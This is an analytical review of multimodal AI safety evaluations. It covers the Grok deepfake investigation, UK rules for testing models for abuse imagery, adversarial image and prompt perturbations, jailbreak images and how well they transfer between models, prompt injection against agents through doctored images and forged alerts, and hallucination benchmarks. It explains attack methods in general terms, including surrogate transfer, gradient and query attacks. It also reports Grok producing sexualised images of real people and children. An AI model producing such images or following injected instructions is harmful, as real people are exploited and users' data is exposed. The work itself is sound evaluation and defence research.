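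A rise for DALL·E 2 was almost inevitable because the researchers altered only the prompts that its filter had rejected. Those prompts had produced no harmful images, so their rate could not fall. Flux has no filter, so altering a prompt could not help it get through and may have made the request less clear. That explanation does not fit DeepFloyd-IF, which also rejected almost nothing but still produced 21 more harmful images. Separate results for altered and unaltered prompts would show how much of each change is due to the optimisation.

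### Edited photographs of real people

MMDT's text-to-image prompts don't include photographs. A user who can only enter text may be able to generate an intimate image of a celebrity, whose face the model may be able to reproduce, but is unlikely to get a recognizable one of a colleague. If a service can also edit photographs, a user could make such an image of anyone whose picture is online.

In its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI lists image-to-image work first among the capabilities that bring new risks. OpenAI explains that DALL·E was a diffusion model, whereas the new generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The new generator is also part of the chat model itself.

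Around the start of 2026, many users of the social network X exploited this kind of editing by having Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, create undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain what it had done to protect users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

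Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* summarises a study by the research group AI Forensics. The researcher, Paul Bouchaud, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images. Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

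These figures show that sexualised images were common, but not how many were illegal. A swimsuit picture may be lawful, and the "18 or younger" group can include 18-year-olds, who are adults. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. If it misclassified one adult in a hundred as 18 or younger, about half of the flags behind the 2% figure would be wrong. The correct flags would still be very serious, since each could be a sexualised picture of a child.

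Bouchaud also found pictures of more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians, and inferred that Grok had no apparent guardrails against images that could be used for propaganda. By comparison, in 2023 DALL·E 3 had a safeguard that removed the names of public figures from prompts.

Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service. The duty to do so is close to a legal requirement for red-teaming before release, although the law does not prescribe the method. Other duties apply after release, such as removing illegal images quickly. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block the site.

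Ofcom is also looking at xAI, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Opening an investigation or ordering a company to keep documents is not a finding that it broke the law. Before making such a finding, Ofcom must send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation on 14 October 2026, nine months after it began.

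The case also shows that a failure rate alone does not measure the scale of harm. A service that produces a million pictures a day and fails on one in a thousand creates a thousand harmful images every day. The Grok account could also share an image on X immediately, so the harm could spread before anyone reported it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

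### What newer system cards report

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web, plan an image, turn a short prompt into a detailed one, and produce several images from one prompt. Checking only the user's words is now less informative, because the instructions that shape the picture may include material the user never typed. Producing several images also gives a harmful request several chances to succeed. OpenAI kept the previous version's core safeguards and added others for the new risks.

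The system card for the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, says the company changed how it measures failure. It used to check whether an image matched a category of content it forbids. It now puts more weight on whether the image could cause real harm, based on how harms have appeared in its products. MMDT's judge checks for a category match, so it can count an image of a glass of wine as a failure.

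OpenAI's new approach is a better way to judge a product, but it gives the evaluator more discretion. A company that decides what counts as real harm can lower its failure rate by changing the definition. Outsiders can check a rule about categories more easily than a judgment about real harm, even if the rule produces some silly verdicts.

OpenAI tested the generator and filters together for both versions of the 2.5 model, Sunburst and Flare. It also runs several separate sets of evaluations for the highest-risk categories involving minors. But OpenAI designed the test prompts itself, so its results can't be compared with MMDT's or another company's.

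OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes two safeguards that apply only after an image exists: an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata, a record of the file's origin attached to the file. Both can help a platform identify an image as synthetic. They do little for someone whose colleagues have already received a fake nude picture of them, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

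OpenAI's index of such documents, *Deployment safety*, now also lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which covers evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. It has a separate model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

### Testing for illegal images

Testers can measure most kinds of harmful output by trying to produce it, but producing child sexual abuse material is itself a crime. In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made by AI (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*, 2026). MMDT's taxonomy includes the category, but a UK tester who ran prompts in that category on an unfiltered model could commit an offence whenever the model complied.

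According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The reported increase of 26,385% implies that it identified 13 the year before. Offenders often train an ordinary model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. A commercial service's filters don't protect against a model that an offender has downloaded and retrained.

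A tester can lawfully measure part of the risk. For example, a company can disconnect the generator and check which written requests the first filter rejects. This gives $a$, but not $g$ or $m$, as defined above. For edits that undress adults, a tester can ask volunteers for permission to use their photographs, but there is no acceptable equivalent for children.

*Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), an article by the UK charity CARE, states that criminal liability had kept developers from doing this kind of safety testing at all. As a result, according to a government memorandum to the UK Parliament, developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

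In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson set out a defence for people who test AI models, covering child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). It replaced a narrower proposal that covered only tests to investigate models made to produce child abuse images.

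The provision is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It covers investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to create it. Testing is the important activity for ordinary developers, whose models have legitimate purposes but may still produce illegal images. The listed offences include creating an intimate image of an adult, so an authorised tester could also examine the kind of editing people did with Grok.

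The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. Breaking a condition can become a criminal offence punishable by a fine. These controls are reasonable, because such a test may leave the tester with a collection of illegal images.

The testing provision of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act received Royal Assent. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), an article by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives that date for the whole Act, but section 255 leaves the start of many other provisions to ministers. In August 2026, the new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to create child abuse images still had no start date. The government says this offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

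The testing provision that came into force on 29 June only gives the Secretary of State the power to create the defence through regulations. A company cannot rely on the defence until those regulations are made and it has an authorisation. The defence would also apply only to the listed offences under UK law, so a company that tests the same model in another country would need separate permission there if that country's law forbids the testing.

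## Images and prompts altered to mislead the model

Optimised inputs rely on adversarial perturbations, which are small, computed changes to an image or a prompt that push a model towards an error.

### A small change in a chosen direction

Suppose an attacker has a photograph $x$ of a cat and wants a model to describe a dog. The attacker picks a photograph $t$ of a dog as the target and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the two photographs nearly the same to the image encoder $E$:

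$$\min_{\delta}\; d\bigl(E(x+\delta),\,E(t)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings, and the bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change so small that a person still sees a cat. The language model works only from the embeddings, so even an excellent model will probably describe a dog.

Random noise of the same strength does much less harm. A colour picture of 500 by 500 pixels contains 750,000 numbers. Suppose a model's output depends equally on all of them, and each changes by the same tiny amount. If the changes go up and down at random, most of them cancel, and the total effect is typically about 870 times that of a single change (the square root of 750,000). If every change pushes the output the same way, the total effect is 750,000 times that of a single change. Real networks are more complicated, but the example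 shows how a faint pattern can mislead a model that handles grainy photographs well.

An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel value, so the bound for prompts limits how much text they may add or replace. A reader can see the alteration.

An attacker can use the same method to jailbreak a model by searching for the image that makes the model most likely to comply, instead of minimizing the distance to a target picture.

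### Full access, transfer and queries

An attacker with full access to a model, such as anyone who has downloaded an open model, can use its parameters to calculate how each pixel affects the output. To attack a closed model, the attacker can build the input on a surrogate model they can access and then try it on the target, though the attack may not transfer. The attacker can also query the target directly, sending one variant after another and keeping the changes that bring the response closer to the goal. This doesn't require a copy of the model, but each query gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

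Different attack routes can produce very different success rates against the same model. To measure how well attacks transfer between models in MMDT, Xu and colleagues attacked three open surrogates of each kind with full access, collected the inputs that fooled them, and tried those inputs on the target models.

### Altered prompts

The prompts for image generators ask for an object, an attribute such as a colour, or a spatial relation such as one object above another. Xu and colleagues publish accuracy on both plain and altered prompts for seven of the eight generators:

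| Model | Plain, all tasks | Altered, all tasks | Share of accuracy kept | Plain, attributes | Altered, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 80.76% | 61.38% | 76% | 98.77% | 58.55% |
| Flux-Dev | 77.02% | 61.60% | 80% | 98.15% | 70.19% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.59% | 54.00% | 76% | 99.71% | 68.39% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 66.08% | 46.80% | 71% | 97.58% | 61.50% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 63.33% | 48.70% | 77% | 97.99% | 62.98% |
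| Openjourney v4 | 63.14% | 46.22% | 73% | 97.54% | 58.59% |
| DALL·E 2 | 61.34% | 46.66% | 76% | 94.22% | 55.72% |

Every generator lost 15 to 19 percentage points overall, with the largest losses on attributes. DALL·E 3 lost 40 points on attributes but only 5 on objects.

The scoring may explain part of that contrast. If the added text pulls a prompt for a cat towards a dog, the generator can draw both animals and still pass the test for the cat. But if the text pulls a prompt for a black bicycle towards white, the generator can't draw the bicycle in both colours, and it fails the test if it draws a white one.

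If the string added to a prompt for a black bicycle contains the word "white", a generator that draws a white bicycle has followed a confusing instruction, so it is doubtful whether the image shows a failure of the model. Xu and colleagues describe only their typos as preserving the prompt's meaning. Typos alone made the surrogate models fail on 31% to 51% of attempts, which is also a problem for users who mistype by accident. But the target models' scores don't seem to include typos, because the results for the two optimisation methods fully account for the published averages on objects.

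DALL·E 3 is better than DALL·E 2 at following prompts in general, but its scores give no sign that it resists altered prompts any better. Xu and colleagues use the two models as an example when they conclude that newer models in a family are more robust. DALL·E 3 draws more of the altered prompts correctly, but both models keep 76% of their original accuracy, and DALL·E 3 loses more points.

They also conclude that prompts built against OpenDalle, an open image generator, transfer best. DALL·E 3's accuracy on prompts from two of the surrogates suggests otherwise:

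| Prompts built against | Objects | Attributes | Spatial relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 87.32% | 59.40% | 51.75% | 58.39% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.80% | 55.45% | 42.61% | 64.17% |

DALL·E 3 scored lower in every task on the prompts built against Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on those built against OpenDalle, but its overall score on them was higher because the two sets have different mixes of tasks. The published scores imply that about 73% of OpenDalle's prompts concern spatial relations, which are hard for all the generators, compared with about 22% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Finding out which surrogate produces the most transferable attacks therefore requires comparing them within each task.

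### Altered images

For image-to-text models, Xu and colleagues generated pictures and altered them so that a surrogate would report a different object, attribute or position. Eight of the ten target models have scores for both the original and the altered pictures:

| Model | Original, all tasks | Altered, all tasks | Original, spatial | Altered, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.89% | 90.04% | 54.15% | 53.79% |
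| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.32% | 70.02% | 33.21% | 28.88% |
| GPT-4V | 87.11% | 85.27% | 50.54% | 48.38% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 85.99% | 83.37% | 56.68% | 54.51% |
| Mini-InternVL | 85.73% | 85.11% | 38.27% | 37.18% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 85.16% | 84.39% | 54.15% | 48.74% |
| CogVLM | 84.39% | 86.50% | 28.16% | 27.45% |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.68% | 84.91% | 37.18% | 37.55% |

Altering the pictures changed the scores of seven of the eight models by less than three points, and two of those scores rose slightly. GPT-4o got 36 fewer of the 1,948 questions right. Its predecessor, GPT-4V, lost almost exactly the same number of points, so GPT-4o is no more robust by this measure.

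LLaVA's loss of 19 points comes mainly from one surrogate, the Mistral version of LLaVA, which also helped select the hallucination items. LLaVA scored 38.30% on pictures built against that surrogate, compared with 92.87% on those built against Qwen-VL and 85.00% on those built against InstructBLIP. The effect was largest for objects; LLaVA recognised 97.84% of them in the original pictures and 26.12% in those built against the Mistral version.

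Most models were poor at spatial questions even when the pictures were unaltered. CogVLM scored 28% on the original pictures, where guessing among the four permitted answers would score about 25%. GPT-4o answered 150 of the 277 spatial questions correctly before the attack and 149 after it. Xu and colleagues call existing multimodal models highly vulnerable to altered inputs and single out spatial questions as the most challenging, but a user with an ordinary photograph would encounter the same weakness on those questions.

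There is strong evidence of high vulnerability for image generators, and for LLaVA when the attack is built on a closely related surrogate model. Attacks built on these surrogates appear to transfer little to the other seven image-to-text models, but this does not show how well those models would withstand attacks built directly against them. Attacks are far more effective when the attacker has full access to the target model. With that access, 99.56% of the attacks on object recognition succeeded against the Mistral version of LLaVA.

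The published ranking also seems to contain a mistake. For most models, the average weights each task by its number of questions. The averages for Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, roughly 79% each, are instead close to a plain mean of the three task scores, which gives 277 spatial questions as much weight as 1,064 object questions. With the usual weighting, the two models would score about 88% and 87%, placing them second and third, behind GPT-4o, rather than ahead of only LLaVA.

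### Do jailbreaking images transfer?

Researchers had already found that the same optimised text could jailbreak multiple language models and the same altered picture could fool multiple image classifiers, so there was good reason to expect that jailbreaking images would also work across models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open image-to-text models, 18 of which they built themselves.

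In one study, researchers started with harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then adjusted a single image until the attacked model became likely to give such answers to many different requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the responses on whether they were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim.

The images jailbroke every model they were optimised against, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But an image optimised against one model did not work on any other, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

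Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that should make it easier for an attack image to transfer between models. In one experiment, four models had the same components and starting values and differed only in their training data. An image built against one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a model continued to train. After three times as much training, the model's harmfulness score with the image was about 40%, not far above its normal 30%.

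Schaeffer and colleagues had to attack eight near-copies of a new model together before an altered image worked almost as well on the new model as on the attacked ones. Even this failed against one near-copy, whose training had begun with the projector alone. They suspect that transfer depends on exactly how the projector passes the image to the language model.

They also suggest that images give an attacker too much freedom. By their rough count, an optimised string of text has at most about $10^{100}$ possible forms, while an image of the size they used has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. An attacker can therefore find an image that exploits peculiarities of eight models without exploiting any weakness of a ninth. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which fits this explanation.

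Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that transferable images may be possible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they tested no commercial models.

### Why other results look different

MMDT, published the following year, does report transfer between the two versions of LLaVA, although they use different language models. The attackers' goals probably explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues only had to make one picture resemble another to the image encoder, and a model with a similar encoder is likely to make the same mistake, whatever language model it uses. A jailbreaking image has to work through the encoder, the projector and the language model, and get the language model to give a useful answer to a forbidden request.

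The results with different surrogate models fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues list a CLIP encoder for the previous version of LLaVA and different encoders for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. Images built to attack InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL had little effect on LLaVA.

Earlier findings are less consistent. Schaeffer and colleagues' review lists four papers as showing transfer, three of which tested attacks meant at least partly to make the model give a wrong or attacker-chosen description of the image. Another paper with that kind of goal found no transfer, so an easier goal does not always make an attack transfer.

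Scoring matters as well. Niu and colleagues (2024) had claimed that jailbreaking images transferred to several open models. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the claim and found reasons to doubt it:

- Niu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense could count.
- They also counted responses that merely repeated the request or described a harmful object in the picture, and some of their images started out as pictures of harmful objects.
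- They did not report how often the target models complied without the image.
- Many of the differences they reported were around 5 points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw success rates vary by about 10 points through chance alone.

The lack of a no-image baseline is the most serious of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the published examples to the same model without any image, and the model produced an almost identical harmful answer, so the image had contributed nothing. MMDT's safety scores with an optimised image also lack this baseline.

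For a company that runs a closed model, the results are fairly reassuring about images built against unrelated open models. The company should be more careful if it also publishes an open model that shares most of its components and training with the closed one. A business that trains an open model a little further has a similar problem, because any attacker can download the original.

### When someone else's image steers an agent

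An agent is a model that takes actions to carry out a task. According to Anthropic, a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Many agents work from screenshots. A user might ask one to find a cheap kettle, and the attacker might be a seller who has uploaded a doctored product photograph. A filter on the user's request would not stop this attack, because the request itself is harmless.

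Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material an agent processes during a task. One planted web page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The danger is greatest when the agent can read private data and act for the user, because it can then send the data to the attacker.

Changes to an image that a person would not notice can steer an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who altered less than 5% of a web page's pixels and succeeded against browsing agents 67% of the time. The survey says that attackers can use full access to the model or transfer an attack from another model, but it does not say which method produced the 67%, so the figure can't settle the dispute over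 transfer.

Wu and colleagues also found that, in some configurations, agents became easier to mislead when they reflected on their plans or compared several before acting. According to the survey, this happens because each extra step gives the altered content another chance to influence the reasoning.

An attacker can also mislead a model with an image that anyone could read. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserts fake but plausible interface elements, such as forged system alerts, into agents' visual input. Its 1,083 cases cover web browsing, desktop and mobile use, documents and video. The attack success rate reached 87.96% across nine models.

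A forged alert needs no surrogate, because any model that can read a screen can read it. It is therefore more practical than optimised pixels for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. But the 87.96% rate is the highest rather than a typical result, and the researchers first identified promising places for each insertion. They could also change anything the agent saw, whereas the kettle seller controls only a product page.

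### Prompt-injection rates in 2025 and 2026

Repeated attempts matter as much for injections as for jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

Attack success also depends heavily on the kind of task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

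Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better than Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's test on graphical interfaces, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, and in 0.54% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting. The 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 would correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so the two tests were probably the same size. With so few scenarios, one success is compatible with a true per-scenario rate from about 1% to 31%.

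The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-use scenarios, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The article also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and therefore also tests with an attacking program that learns from its attempts. In the coding test, however, the program learned on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to the new ones. The results for Opus 5 therefore measure transfer, and an attacker who could adapt to Opus 5 itself might do better:

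| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 17.44% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, without reasoning | 0.41% | 8 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in up to a third of the scenarios. Reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.8, but its effect on Opus 5 is uncertain, so the result from Wu and colleagues is not a general rule.

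Anthropic also compared its models with those of other companies, using 1,130 attacks from a public competition. It developed the test with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other AI developers. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
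| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gap is large, and the conditions did not obviously favour Anthropic, which tested its own models without extra safeguards while the others may have had some. But Anthropic ran the test, and because it has worked on these kinds of attack for several releases, it may also have trained its models against similar ones. Anthropic sets aside the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro because competitors had developed some of the attacks against that model. A surrogate model is at the same unfair disadvantage when it is also a target.

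Safeguards outside the model can contribute as much as the model. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

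The older Sonnet 4 was safer with the improved safeguards than Opus 4.5 was with the earlier ones. Anthropic still considers a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and says that no browser agent is immune.

All these tests use planted instructions, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of how a model handles optimised pixels. Some of Anthropic's products use probes, which check incoming material for anything that looks like an instruction. A product photograph with a faint computed pattern contains no readable instruction, so a probe might miss it. A second safeguard in some products blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. This should work better against altered images, because sending a user's files to a stranger is equally suspicious whatever caused it. Developers can also train models on altered inputs, but checking actions doesn't require them to anticipate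 the alteration.

Customers can rarely compare these risks between companies. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published one test, which covered connections to outside services, used known attacks and reported a single score. Meta had published one set of 97 tasks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

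## Errors on distracting, misleading and unfamiliar inputs

Models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with the input. An image-to-text model hallucinates when it describes something the picture doesn't show, such as a dog in an empty basket. A text-to-image model hallucinates when its picture departs from the prompt, for example by adding an object the prompt didn't mention, leaving out one it did, or drawing the right objects in the wrong number, colour or position.

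### Six scenarios

Xu and colleagues test both kinds of model in six scenarios. The examples here are invented:

| Scenario | Prompt for an image generator | Question about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A sheep next to a tractor | How many pens, mugs and lamps are on this ordinary desk? |
| Distraction | A lighthouse, with stray programming symbols around the word | How many boats are there? (Red boxes surround two of the four.) |
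| Counterfactual reasoning | A bowl of pears and a spoon, but imagine the spoon gone | How many pears would be left if someone took one? |
| Co-occurrence | A penguin beside a typewriter | What is on the birthday cake? (An editor has removed the candles.) |
| Misleading context | A square clock, after a paragraph about round ones | What colour is the umbrella? (There is no umbrella.) |
| Text in images | The word "dessert", after an explanation of "desert" | What is written on the sign? (It reads "bakrey".) |

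Most scenarios have separate tasks for objects, counts, attributes such as colour, and positions. Image-to-text models usually also get questions about actions.

The term "hallucination" is used broadly here and can include errors in reasoning. A model that gives the wrong number of remaining pears may have seen all of them but subtracted incorrectly. Some answer keys are also odd. One sample question asks what emotion a man would show if his snowboard suddenly slid away while he was posing. The accepted answers are all synonyms for "happy", so a model that answered "alarmed" would be marked wrong.

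### No model reached 50%

These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the image-to-text models:

| Model | Average | Misleading | Text | Natural | Distraction | Counterfactual | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 46.9 | 70.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| Nova Lite | 45.6 | 80.4 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 64.9 | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.6 | 43.2 | 36.8 | 25.3 | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
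| Llama 3.2 Vision | 44.6 | 45.0 | 38.8 | 24.5 | 65.5 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4V | 42.2 | 52.2 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 54.4 | 45.9 | 51.4 |
| CogVLM | 35.1 | 26.2 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 65.3 | 30.8 | 44.9 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 48.6 | 28.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 34.8 | 28.2 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 57.9 | 39.1 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.4 | 34.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 | 59.5 | 19.9 | 44.4 |
| Mini-InternVL | 31.3 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 61.1 | 43.4 | 44.6 |

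And these are the accuracies for the image generators:

| Model | Average | Misleading | Text | Natural | Distraction | Counterfactual | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux-Dev | 39.7 | 23.8 | 60.4 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 20.3 | 48.0 |
| DALL·E 3 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 21.2 | 33.4 | 54.3 | 33.5 | 44.2 |
| Nova Canvas | 34.3 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 31.4 | 47.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 |
| DALL·E 2 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 11.2 | 23.6 | 43.8 | 18.1 | 38.4 |
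| Openjourney v4 | 26.7 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 39.3 | 16.3 | 30.2 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 17.2 | 37.8 | 15.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 25.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 | 21.5 | 40.8 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 24.7 | 30.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 | 39.0 | 13.3 | 27.0 |

Low scores were expected because the researchers kept the items that their surrogate models found hardest. The ranking of the models is more informative, but Amazon's lead among the image-to-text models depends on the misleading-questions scenario, where Nova Lite scored 80.4% and GPT-4o 43.2%. The scoring rule for that scenario checks for words such as "no". Without that scenario, GPT-4o averages 44.9%, Llama 3.2 44.5% and Nova Pro 42.1%, and Nova Lite drops to fifth place.

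Flux's reported score on misleading prompts is probably wrong. The summary table gives 23.8%, while a more detailed table gives 41.6%. The four task scores beside the second figure average 35.6%. If Flux did score 35.6%, its average across all six scenarios would be 41.6%, so the overall average may have been entered in the wrong cell. With the corrected score, Flux would still rank first overall but fall slightly behind Nova Canvas on misleading prompts. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues name DALL·E 3 as the best generator on average, which none of the three figures supports.

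Newer image-to-text models still hallucinate often on difficult questions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports these rates, where lower is better:

| Model | Overall | Whether an object is present | Relations between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8% | 16.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 14.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 23.0% | 35.5% |
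| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 22.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 9.5% | 27.0% |

The rates hardly changed from one version to the next. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, did better overall than either Gemini model and had the lowest rate in both other columns. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts how often it will hallucinate on this test.

### Which scenarios make a difference

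A score of 58% under distraction doesn't show that the distraction caused the errors. For that, a tester needs the same questions without it. Xu and colleagues publish this comparison only for the surrogates, on all the candidates before selection. The averages for the image-to-text surrogates below leave out questions about actions, which have no counterfactual version:

| Surrogate | Plain | With distraction | With a hypothetical change |
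|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 42.9% | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenDalle | 49.2% | 47.8% | 25.8% |
| Kandinsky | 48.9% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA (Mistral) | 48.9% | 47.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 48.3% | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 40.4% | 38.8% | 34.9% |

The first three are image generators. Programming symbols and red boxes lowered the surrogates' scores by less than two points, so Xu and colleagues' statement that such distractors easily trigger hallucinations is too strong, at least for these models. Hypothetical changes lowered scores by 16 to 23 points for the generators and by 5 to 15 points for the image-to-text models.

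Generators may do badly on hypothetical changes because the prompt still names the object to leave out. In the pear example, a generator that draws everything the prompt mentions will draw the spoon. DALL·E 3 did best of the eight, with 33.5%. If the testers used it through ChatGPT, which rewrites prompts, it benefited from the rewriting, because a language model can work out the final scene and describe only that. Xu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

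### Counting and position

Image generators did worst at counting and placing objects. In the natural selection scenario, they got the number right for between 11% and 41% of objects. When the prompt asked for three objects in given positions, no generator scored above 4.8%.

Selection isn't to blame for the scores on position, because the surrogates scored only about 1% on all 2,000 candidates. Confusing left and right can't explain scores this low either. Suppose the prompt asks for a ball above a cup, with a glove to the left of both. A generator that drew all three and placed them at random would still get everything right about one time in six:

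$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The ball is above the cup half the time, and each of the three objects is equally likely to be furthest left. So unless the scoring was stricter than Xu and colleagues describe, most of the images must have lacked an object or contained one that the detector missed.

The results were much better with two objects. DALL·E 3 placed them correctly for 65.3% of the unaltered prompts in the adversarial set, and Flux did for 56.1%. That set is easier because it includes only objects that a surrogate model could draw.

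Some of the measured errors may come from the detector rather than the image generator. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) scores images from six newer generators with a pipeline that also accepts synonyms, so a detected "sofa" can satisfy a request for a couch. Removing the synonyms lowered scores by 43% to 76%. People confirmed 96.6% of the boxes the pipeline drew around objects, but this check doesn't measure how many objects the pipeline missed. Even when synonyms were accepted, the generators struggled with numbers, positions and matching attributes to the right object.

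Other recent tests also show that position is a persistent weakness. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 generators on ten kinds of spatial prompt. GPT-Image-1 scored 60.5% overall and Google's Nano Banana 61.7%, but both scored between 30% and 34% on two of the three kinds that require spatial reasoning.

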